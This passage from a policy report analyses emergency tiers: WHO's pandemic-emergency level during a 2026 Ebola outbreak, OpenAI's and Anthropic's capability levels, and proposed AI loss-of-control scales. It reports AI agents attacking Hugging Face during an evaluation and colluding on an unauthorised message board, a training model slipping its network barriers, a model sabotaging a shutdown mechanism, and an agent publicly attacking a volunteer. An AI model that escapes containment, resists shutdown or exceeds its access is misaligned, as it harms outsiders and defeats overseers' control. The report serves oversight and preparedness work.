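Zhang and Guo consider the new tier an important and underrated extension of WHO's powers, but critics they cite call it "a change that made no changes". The critics are right that it does not address the hesitation of January 2020, because the committee was then stuck on whether to declare a PHEIC, and the threshold for that has not changed. The new tier could even delay national responses further, since governments now have an official reason to regard a PHEIC as the level before the one that matters.

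### Ebola in 2026

WHO first considered applying the new tier to a major outbreak in May 2026, when a rare form of Ebola, caused by Bundibugyo virus, spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and reached Uganda. It had no approved vaccine or treatment. On 17 May Tedros determined that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported eight confirmed and 246 suspected cases in the Congolese province of Ituri and two more confirmed cases in Kampala, and warned that the real outbreak could be much larger.

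Tedros was the first director-general to declare a PHEIC before convening the emergency committee, according to WHO (2026). He acted two days after officials first reported the spread of the disease, and the committee agreed with both of his decisions when it met on 19 May. The hesitation of 2020 did not recur, although WHO still had no intermediate alert. But both affected governments had cooperated. If a government disputes a declaration, the regulations require a longer procedure involving the committee.

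The two days are also a small part of the total delay. WHO staff thought the outbreak had begun a couple of months earlier, according to Anderson's (2026) report on the briefing for Health Policy Watch. Fighting in Ituri had disrupted health care, the early symptoms resembled malaria, and the usual test could not detect this species of the virus. An additional tier would not have helped while nobody knew there was an outbreak.

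WHO advised other countries not to restrict travel. Anderson reports that by 20 May the United States had banned citizens of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda and Sudan from entering. If governments impose such bans despite WHO's advice, countries will still have a reason to fear the declaration.

The new tier can also make an ordinary PHEIC sound less serious, because WHO now has to say whether an emergency is a pandemic emergency, and a "no" can be reassuring. The headline of Anderson's article called the outbreak "a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk". This fairly summarized WHO's assessment that the risk was high in the region and low worldwide, but a distant government could read the headline as a reason to wait.

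In August the committee expressed grave concern about the epidemic's rapid growth. Tedros again found that it was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By 17 November the Democratic Republic of the Congo had reported 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, more deaths than in any earlier Ebola epidemic except West Africa's from 2014 to 2016. There had also been cases in Kenya and Nigeria, but no new ones in the latest update. WHO extended the PHEIC on 18 November, and there is no sign that it has declared a pandemic emergency for this or any other disease.

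An epidemic can therefore kill thousands of people without reaching the top tier, which requires wide spread in several countries or a high risk of it. As a result, a government that saves its main effort for a pandemic emergency may do little about a very deadly regional epidemic. It is unclear whether any government has done so in this case. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the response has expanded significantly and that insecurity is the greatest obstacle to expanding it further.

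## Risk levels used by AI developers

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rate how dangerous their models' abilities are and tie safeguards to the ratings. These ratings are *capability levels*, which apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. An *emergency tier* is a level declared in response to an event that is under way or thought to be imminent. Australia's fire agencies similarly distinguish the danger rating for a day, which applies even if there is no fire, from the warning for a fire already burning. The comparison is imperfect because a fire danger rating falls when the weather cools, whereas a model keeps its abilities.

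Capability levels are the AI tiers that developers have used in practice. The people who must act on them are mostly the developer's own engineers and executives, so the levels are more like Britain's response levels for guards than a public warning.

### Four levels in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act alone. OpenAI was to score each model before and after adding safeguards. The second score determined what the company could do with the model.

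| Level | Example of a cyber ability at this level | Train it further? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with tasks such as translation | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | Makes key attack tasks more than twice as fast | Yes | Yes |
| High | Finds valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help | Yes | No |
| Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in any software without human help | No | No |

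If a model scored high or critical before safeguards, OpenAI also had to tighten its security to prevent the model from being stolen. According to the framework, gradations would help the company get ahead of growing threats and tailor its safeguards. But the framework attached no measure to medium that did not also apply to low, so one of those two tiers was redundant if each tier must change some action.

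The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the High and Critical levels, explaining that low and medium "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". OpenAI said in its announcement that the two remaining thresholds map to specific commitments. The two thresholds still create three tiers, because models below High form an unlabeled tier with its own permissions.

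One reason to keep the lower levels was that they let outsiders see a model becoming more dangerous before it reached a level with consequences. Britain's five threat levels similarly let analysts report a change without altering security at every site. Under the 2025 version, a model just short of High has the same rating as a harmless one. OpenAI has committed to publishing test results for major releases, so the information may still be available, but readers have to find it in a technical document.

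### The same words with different meanings

Under its 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model that initially scored high if safeguards brought its risk down to medium, and limiting access to trusted users could count as a safeguard. Fortune (2025) therefore slightly overstated the change when it reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above medium but would now consider releasing high-risk models with safeguards.

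OpenAI's method of judging safeguards changed more. In 2023 it planned to repeat its danger tests on the model with safeguards in place and score it again. The 2025 version of its framework calls that approach flawed. The level now describes only the model's abilities, so it no longer shows how dangerous the model is to release. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges separately whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

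The definition of Critical also changed between the 2023 and 2025 versions, so a model that is Critical under one is not necessarily Critical under the other. In cybersecurity, the threshold fell. A model was Critical in 2023 if it could exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", but in 2025 it was enough to do so in many well-defended, important systems. In biology, the threshold rose. A model that let anyone make a known biological weapon was Critical in 2023, but the 2025 version reserves the tier for novel threats and for models that can make a dangerous agent with no human involved.

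Even within the 2025 version, the safeguards required at a given level can become weaker. If a rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm what the rival has done and conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

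### What High and Critical require

OpenAI must have suitable security while developing a model rated High and adequate safeguards before releasing it. If the model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before using it on a large scale inside the company. A High rating in AI self-improvement, which became a tracked area in 2025, requires only the security during development.

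A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework also requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is the strongest requirement in the document, but the appendices, which describe the High standard at length, do not set out a Critical one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, criticized OpenAI for not yet having worked out its response to Critical abilities.

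OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it does not seem to have done so. In August 2026, weeks after OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company said it would "evolve" the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite. In late October, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) still cited the April 2025 version.

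In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework on legal compliance, which kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. It also mentions "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by the end of November.

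### Acting without a finding

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, though it had not established that the model was High. OpenAI had already said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level.

Precaution makes sense because it is much easier to show through testing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that fails a test may pass it later with better tools or instructions. The 2025 framework therefore treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A developer that waited for proof of an ability would often apply the safeguards late.

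In May 2025, Anthropic's risk scale consisted of numbered AI Safety Levels, each combining requirements for security and for release. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 that month, it applied the third level's protections without having determined that the model needed them.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and introduced narrower thresholds. Of these, CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. OpenAI divides its biological thresholds at roughly the same point. It should be easier for a company to declare that a narrow threshold has been reached, because a finding about biology then commits it only to measures against biological misuse. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2023 for rating each area separately, saying that targeted safeguards reduce the need for broader, more disruptive ones.

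Anthropic's new labels are harder for outsiders to understand. Someone who remembers that Level 2 was the ordinary level on the old scale could easily assume that CB-2 is routine, when it is the more serious of the two weapons thresholds.

### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after several days of tests, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever Astra acted as an agent, including in training.

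On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company restarted it on 28 August.

Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. The evidence was that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a web page. It had also turned an ordinary user account into one with full control in a well-defended operating system, and had used two previously unknown flaws during a test on 20 recent browser vulnerabilities.

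OpenAI first limited access to the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers, with a programme for defenders to follow. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

It is tempting to credit the label with all of these steps, but the framework required few of them outright.

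| Step in 2026 | Reason OpenAI gave | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing Astra work that fell short of new security controls | It could not rule out Critical | Partly: a model forecast to reach Critical needs extra safeguards, but OpenAI chose which |
| Monitoring every use of Astra with tools | The same | Partly, for the same reason |
| Pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach, along with the evidence on Astra | No |
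| Holding the largest training run until 28 August | Training needed stronger safeguards first | Unclear: the run was for future versions of Astra, which OpenAI had not yet rated |
| Limiting advanced cyber work to testers | The Critical designation | Partly: safeguards had to be sufficient, and limiting access is one of several options |

The monitoring is the best evidence that the rating itself changed what staff did. OpenAI says it added the monitoring requirement for all use of Astra with tools after its determination of 7 August. It estimates that such monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever is monitored. The two-week pause is weaker evidence, because *Path to Astra* describes it as a response to the breach.

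In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, adopting that tier's safeguards without claiming to have proved the model's abilities. In August, when it used the phrase "cannot rule out", it adopted some of the consequences of Critical but not the strongest, the general halt to development. The phrase in effect created a tier between High and Critical, with its own actions but no entry in the framework.

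That tier lasted 25 days. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it announced in the same post that the safeguards were sufficient for release, so the instruction to halt development had no visible effect after the designation. OpenAI may have needed those weeks to test the model and build the safeguards, which would fit the framework's purpose. But outsiders can't tell whether that was the reason or whether OpenAI delayed the label until using it had no downside for the company.

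Outsiders also have little to measure the safeguards against, because *Path to Astra* describes the protections for this one model but does not set out a general Critical standard. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, though other layers of protection might have caught it. OpenAI itself judged whether that was good enough for a Critical model.

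### Why a developer might avoid declaring a level

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do about a model. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the company's board can reverse. So the people who decide whether a model has reached a risk level are also responsible for the cost of the measures that follow.

Suppose that the hypothetical operator from earlier, which bore the whole loss of 100 from a disaster, now bears only a fifth of any loss and the rest falls on other people. The operator's own loss is 20, or 8 if it spends 5 on restrictions. Restricting is now worthwhile for the operator only above a disaster probability of 42 per cent, instead of 8 per cent. Shutting down is never worthwhile, since it costs 30 to avoid a loss of 20.

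This operator will never declare the top level if doing so obliges it to shut down, but if it can impose restrictions "as a precaution", it will do so when the danger is fairly likely. A precautionary category can therefore lead to action that a strict rule would not, and it is especially useful when whoever applies the rule also bears the consequences.

No one has shown that a developer withheld a level for this reason. OpenAI did declare Critical, and the example leaves out other reasons it has to be careful, such as its reputation and the risk of lawsuits. OpenAI did say, though, that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays". According to an OpenAI essay reported in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Officials in other fields have hesitated for similar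 reasons, as local governments did before Hurricane Alicia.

Precaution lets a developer treat model after model as High without ever finding out which of them were, and then no one can tell whether the precautions were necessary. A time limit would help. The US task force on the terrorism colour code wanted raised levels to lapse unless officials could justify them, but for an AI model the default should be the opposite. If the developer still cannot rule out Critical after, say, 30 days, the full Critical rules would apply. OpenAI would have met that deadline with Astra.

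### When the top level becomes ordinary

Within about two months of the first Critical designation, OpenAI had released at least two more Critical models, on very different terms. In October it offered GPT-6.1 Terra to all individual subscribers to its Plus and Pro plans, and to business customers, education customers and outside developers. OpenAI's example of work for Terra, according to Help Net Security, is copying invoice details into accounting software. In November the company released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. That model had helped produce working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

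Both ratings may be correct, since the framework rates abilities and Terra has the protections that OpenAI built for Astra. But a customer who hears that a model is Critical cannot tell whether it is a bookkeeping tool or something that only approved security researchers may use. The word adds to the confusion because "critical" is also the highest threat level on Britain's terrorism scale, where it has never lasted more than a few days at a time, while OpenAI uses it for a lasting property of a product on general sale.

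The scale also has no level above Critical for models much more capable than GPT-6.1 Astra, and it does not distinguish Critical models that are ready for release from those that are not. In November OpenAI was still holding back Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If most new flagship models are Critical, staff will learn little more from the label than Americans learned from yellow after 2002, and they will have to rely on the safety reviews instead.

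The largest interruptions OpenAI has described also came from events. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to get past the network barriers and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post. No model had moved to a new capability level, and the Preparedness Framework has no tier for such an event, only a "fast track" that lets the advisory group review an urgent risk quickly. The 2023 version of the framework called for safety drills at least once a year, but the 2025 version gave them a lower priority.

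OpenAI has since added something closer to an emergency tier to its monitoring. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a well-designed call to action because it names who must act, sets a deadline and makes stopping the default. However, it covers only one activity inside one company and doesn't alert anyone outside.

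### How many risk tiers?

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss common tiers for AI risk. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the discussion. It says the number of tiers should depend on how much risk society will tolerate and on where the risk comes from. Its example has four tiers (acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable), but it does not argue for a particular number.

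The first and last of those labels imply a decision, but "risky" and "dangerous" do not, and readers may disagree about which is worse. The memo's other recommendations are more useful because they support different numbers of tiers.

Some of the experts' recommendations favour fewer tiers. They wanted each tier to have its own safeguards, so there can be only as many tiers as there are distinct sets of safeguards that a developer or regulator can define. They also wanted a safety buffer below each threshold, so that a measurement error would not put a dangerous system in too low a tier. Suppose a test scores risk from 0 to 100 and can be wrong by 10 points. The buffers would move systems up a tier across 20 points of the scale if there were two thresholds, and across 40 points if there were four. With four, many ratings would reflect the error in the test. Caputo and colleagues add that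 buffers should be larger at higher thresholds, so closely spaced tiers would be hardest to use at the highest risk levels, where they matter most.

OpenAI's "cannot rule out" resembles such a buffer, but a buffer would have placed Astra in the higher tier immediately, with all of that tier's consequences.

The strongest argument for more tiers comes from the memo's idea of a risk budget, under which a developer would choose its own safeguards and add them until its system fell into an acceptable tier. In the memo's invented example, one safeguard costs 500,000 dollars and makes it 10 per cent harder to draw out a dangerous ability. If tiers are wide, an improvement that small will rarely change a system's tier, so a company has little reason to pay for it. With narrower tiers, it would do so more often. More tiers would help only if tests can detect a 10 per cent improvement, and Caputo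 and colleagues regard the science of measuring AI risk as immature.

The memo also proposes basing tiers on expected harm, which depends only partly on a model's abilities. A system could then move up a tier after release because someone found a new way around its safeguards, even though the model had not changed. OpenAI's levels would stay the same in that case, since they describe the model without its safeguards. Officials would learn more about the present danger from tiers based on harm, but developers would have to estimate what attackers are likely to do, and the experts thought governments were better placed to supply that information.

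In an essay of 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of capability thresholds shared by all developers, Free Press Journal reports. Developers could pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. The company currently favours basing the thresholds on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Shared thresholds would reduce the disadvantage of being the only developer to stop. Perplexity also gives a number that is hard to dispute, but it does not measure whether a model can break into a computer or help to make a weapon, so each threshold would still need separate evidence of the model's abilities.

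## Emergency scales proposed for AI

There is no agreed point at which an AI failure becomes an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found "no clear thresholds" for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. *Loss of control* means that an AI system's operators can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what it does. Capability levels such as OpenAI's High and Critical do not provide these thresholds, because they rate what a model can do, whether or not an incident has occurred.

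Researchers have proposed several sets of tiers for AI emergencies, but nobody appears to have tested any of them on the operators or officials who would use them.

### What governments have adopted

As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted an emergency scale for loss of control of AI. China has come closest. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, adopted a guide to emergencies at generative AI services on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The guide defines four levels of severity, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The level depends partly on how important the affected services and data are and on how much business is lost, according to MLex's *China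 issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

The guide is for companies that provide AI services, and its ten incident categories include content breaches and data leaks. It could cover a model that escapes its operators' control, but it was not designed around that danger.

European and American rules set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York will allow 72 hours for safety incidents under a law that takes effect in January 2027. These rules do not establish what a government should do with the reports it receives.

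Part of the difficulty is that definitions of loss of control vary widely. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions from laws, research papers and expert statements. Under a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, a system behaving contrary to its instructions counts as loss of control. Other definitions require that humans have no clear path to regaining control. A coding assistant that edits a file it was told to leave alone would meet the first definition but fall far short of the second. Stix and colleagues worry that this vagueness will encourage "crying wolf" over minor events and make real warning signs harder to recognise.

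### Four proposals compared

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a warning scale on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts incidents by the response they justify, while Stix and colleagues sort them by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) offers rules for deciding whether an incident needs an international response.

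| Proposal | Tiers | What separates the tiers | Attached action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Six: baseline, low, medium, high, severe, emergency | Where worrying behaviour appears, how often, and whether it does harm | None |
| Gruetzemacher | Three: class 0, class 1, class 2 | How drastic a response the incident justifies | Local containment; restrictions on infrastructure; widespread shutdown |
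| Stix and colleagues | Three: deviation, bounded, strict | Severity and persistence | None specific to a tier |
| Gomez and colleagues | Three: discard, alert, escalate | Eight criteria, applied in order | No international response; share information or offer support; coordinate internationally |

The three degrees of loss of control in the *Playbook* are better suited to planning than to warning. "Deviation" covers harm below an existing US government threshold for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction, so by the time anyone could declare it, no response could help. An official in the first hours of an incident would also struggle to choose between the first two, because persistence only becomes clear once people have tried to stop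 the system.

### The Institute's scale, from baseline to emergency

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow their method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs that would precede an attack and watch for them. Their seven signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals that training instilled by mistake, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The warning level rises as evidence of these signs accumulates.

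| Level | Label and colour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline (white) | No signs in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1 | Low (green) | Signs only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Medium (yellow) | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings pointing to the same sign |
| 3 | High (orange) | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two or more signs together |
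| 4 | Severe (red) | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Emergency (black) | Controls and corrections fail, with harm at scale |

The report describes this as a five-level scale, presumably because it does not count the baseline as a warning. In practice the bottom two levels, white and green, would go unused, like the lowest colours of the US terrorism scale. The report says that all seven signs have already appeared in experiments, academic research and products in use. One of its examples is an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. That experiment alone would fit level 1, but any incident in a product in use rules level 1 out. The report takes no position on the current level, but on its own evidence the level must be at least 2.

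The paper also sets a low bar for some of its evidence. It counts security flaws in AI-written code as a sign that models pursue the wrong goal, citing an analysis that found flaws in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 files. Careless code is a real problem, but if it raises the level on the scale, officials will learn little from that level about whether operators are losing control.

The step from level 3 to level 4 is meant to be the important one. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says it depends on whether the situation can, in theory, be reversed. The printed criteria do not quite match this, because level 4 lists measurable harm, and even a small, quickly repaired harm is measurable. It is also unclear whether meeting one criterion is enough for level 4.

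It is also unclear how the level would ever fall, which was a weakness of the US colour code too. Evidence that a model has deceived its operators remains after the developer fixes the model, and the scale sets no period after which old incidents stop counting.

The authors hope that policymakers will use the levels to decide when to intervene, and they promise further publications on how to reduce the risk. The scale does not yet include calls to action, so officials would have to work out the response themselves.

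### Classes defined by the response

Gruetzemacher instead classifies incidents by the response they call for. Class 0 incidents need only local measures that affect at most a single facility. Class 1 incidents justify significant restrictions on the infrastructure that AI systems depend on, such as computing and networks. Class 2 incidents justify a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure, which would itself do catastrophic harm.

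Each class changes the response, so the scale passes the basic test for a useful tier. Gruetzemacher also gives a reason for having few classes. He argues that once an incident is too big to stop at one data centre, stopping it at two or three is unlikely to be enough, so the response has to jump from small to large. If he is right, a tier between class 0 and class 1 would have no sensible action attached.

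The scale also recommends different responses to accidents and to deliberate threats. For accidents, such as automated systems reacting to one another too fast for anyone to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends *circuit-breakers*, which stop a process automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge. For a system that is working against its operators, he recommends a ladder of measures, with more senior officials authorising each step. Nobody should relax a step until they have verified that the threat is gone, because the system might otherwise start again.

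At the top of the scale, a false alarm could be as bad as many disasters. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks that circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for class 2, and that a decision at that level needs very strong evidence and the highest political authority. He admits that strong evidence may be hard to get quickly.

Gruetzemacher's scale is weakest at the bottom, where class 0 conflicts with his definition of loss of control. He limits the term to cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, but describes class 0 as including events that a developer can easily stop without help. Officials are most likely to see events of this kind first.

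### Escalation rules applied to ten incidents

Unlike the others, Gomez and colleagues applied their rules to real cases. An assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the incident is within scope. The assessor then immediately escalates three kinds of event, even if no harm has been confirmed: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the developer's loss of control over the model. Otherwise, the assessor considers whether the incident is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it can be reversed and whether the incident was a near miss.

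Five of the ten incidents were rated "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". A state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool triggered immediate escalation. When a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work, the rating was only "alert". The rules worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear.

Harm that builds up was harder to assess. Thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Each image scored 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale. The incident passed the severity test only when the researchers treated the images as one cluster, and even then it did not reach level 4 in any category of harm. The decision to escalate it therefore depended partly on the assessors' judgement.

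Gomez and colleagues also found that many legal thresholds require confirmed harm, which can be too late. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may see the theft but never the attack that follows. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some thresholds are impractical under time pressure. For example, a duty officer cannot quickly decide whether an incident infringes EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

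The researchers who designed the rules were the only people to apply them in the exercise, and they say that other assessors might have judged the cases differently. They suggest exercises with people from several kinds of organisation as the next step.

### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of July 2026 is a useful test case because it was serious, ambiguous and slow to come to light. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

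METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

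All four proposals were drafted before these details were public. The ratings below are this report's interpretation of the proposals' wording.

| Proposal | Plausible rating | What the rating would have told an official to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Level 1 (low) or level 4 (severe) | Nothing specific in either case |
| Gruetzemacher | Class 0, or too minor for the scale | Leave containment to the developer |
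| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Nothing specific |
| Gomez and colleagues | Escalate, or perhaps alert | Coordinate with other governments, or share information |

The Institute's scale gives the widest range of possible levels for the incident. Level 1 could apply because it covers signs seen only in research or controlled evaluations, and the agents were in an evaluation. Level 4 could apply because it includes measurable harm, and a real company had been attacked. Level 3 is also possible because the agents showed two of the seven signs: they acquired access they were not entitled to, and they coordinated in a way that got round human control. The scale uses an incident's setting as a guide to its severity, but the setting is not a reliable guide when an evaluation affects the outside world.

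The choice of tier would have mattered even if no actions were attached to it. A minister told the risk was "low" would probably have left the matter to OpenAI, while one told it was "severe" might have called an emergency meeting. But neither would have learned from the rating which systems to disconnect or whom to warn.

The result under Gomez and colleagues' rules depends on whether the developer had lost control. OpenAI could apparently contain the agents once it knew what they were doing, but for about a week it did not know. If that ignorance counts as loss of control, the breach called for immediate escalation; otherwise, it might have produced only an alert as a near miss. The first step in the rules is to determine whether AI was a cause. Anyone who could not do so before 20 July would have been unable to move past that step for the four days after Hugging Face's announcement.

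Gruetzemacher's distinction between accidents and adversaries is hard to apply. The agents deliberately attacked a company, which looks adversarial, but they seem to have been trying to understand a test rather than escape human control. An official would have had to choose between an automatic stop and graduated, authorised measures before anyone knew the agents' aim.

### How many tiers the available measures support

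A better starting point is to list what people can do. They can alert those concerned and prepare. They can restrict a model's access or pause some of the work on it, as OpenAI did in September 2026. On a small scale, Google paused its Gemini model's generation of images of people in 2024. In early 2026, Chinese regulators restricted the AI agent OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies. Developers can also shut the affected models down, and the companies that supply their computing power can cut them off.

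As in the earlier cost example, the right number of tiers depends on when each measure has the lowest expected cost. Suppose an uncontrolled incident would cause a loss of 1,000. Alerting people costs 1 and cuts the loss to 700, because they respond sooner. Restricting the model costs 20 and cuts the loss to 200. Shutting it down costs 150 and cuts the loss to 10, since some damage may already have been done. If the incident has a probability p of getting out of control, the expected costs are 1,000p for carrying on, 1 + 700p for alerting, 20 + 200p for restricting and 150 + 10p for shutting down.

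| Probability | Carry on | Alert | Restrict | Shut down | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.7 | 20.2 | 150 | Carry on |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 22 | 150 | Alert |
| 10% | 100 | 71 | 40 | 151 | Restrict |
| 50% | 500 | 351 | 120 | 155 | Restrict |
| 80% | 800 | 561 | 180 | 158 | Shut down |

The thresholds are at about 0.3, 4 and 68 per cent. Three measures therefore support four tiers, including normal operation. The numbers are invented, but the measures would stay in the same order even if the numbers changed by a fairly large amount.

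Two restrictions deserve separate tiers only if they differ greatly in cost and effect. For example, a fifth tier could be added for a partial restriction, such as blocking only the riskiest tools, that costs 10 and cuts the loss to 400. This restriction has the lowest expected cost only when p is between 3 and 5 per cent, and even then it saves at most about 9 per cent compared with the best other measure. Nobody can estimate the probability of a new kind of disaster that precisely.

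The top threshold depends heavily on how disruptive a shutdown would be. If hospitals and businesses had prepared for one, reducing the loss from 150 to 75, a shutdown would be the best choice from a probability of about 29 per cent. Writing about infrastructure, Gruetzemacher similarly argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know that society can cope. Preparing for a shutdown could bring the decision forward more than any change of label.

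These figures count losses to everyone. As in the earlier example, a developer that bore only a fifth of the loss would restrict its model much later and never shut it down, so it should not be the only party that can declare the upper tiers.

### Draft labels and calls to action

Officials cannot measure a probability directly, so each threshold has to be something they can observe. The draft below labels its tiers with verbs so that people who hear only the label still learn the main action.

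| Tier and label | Threshold | Call to action for developers | Call to action for officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | No credible report is waiting for an answer | Monitor systems and rehearse stopping them | Publish the date of the latest review |
| 1. Prepare | A credible report suggests that an AI system is acting outside its limits | Check your systems, save the records and report within 12 hours; put someone with authority to stop them on duty | Warn other developers and likely targets |
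| 2. Restrict | A system has affected outsiders without permission, or its developer misses the deadline | Cut the affected models off from outside networks and tools; pause similar work until you find the cause | Send an independent team to check; tell victims what to look for |
| 3. Shut down | The activity continues despite restrictions, or nobody can show that it has stopped | Stop every copy of the affected models; restart only after an outside check | Have computing suppliers cut off any copy that the developer cannot stop |

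In the Hugging Face case, officials could have declared "prepare" on 16 July if the attack showed any sign of automation. Every developer running hacking evaluations would then have had to check whether its agents were responsible. OpenAI might have discovered its agents' role a few days sooner, though a quick check could have missed it. Once OpenAI had identified its agents as the source, "restrict" would have applied, whether or not the agents were in an evaluation. "Shut down" would have applied only if the activity had continued or OpenAI could not show that it had stopped.

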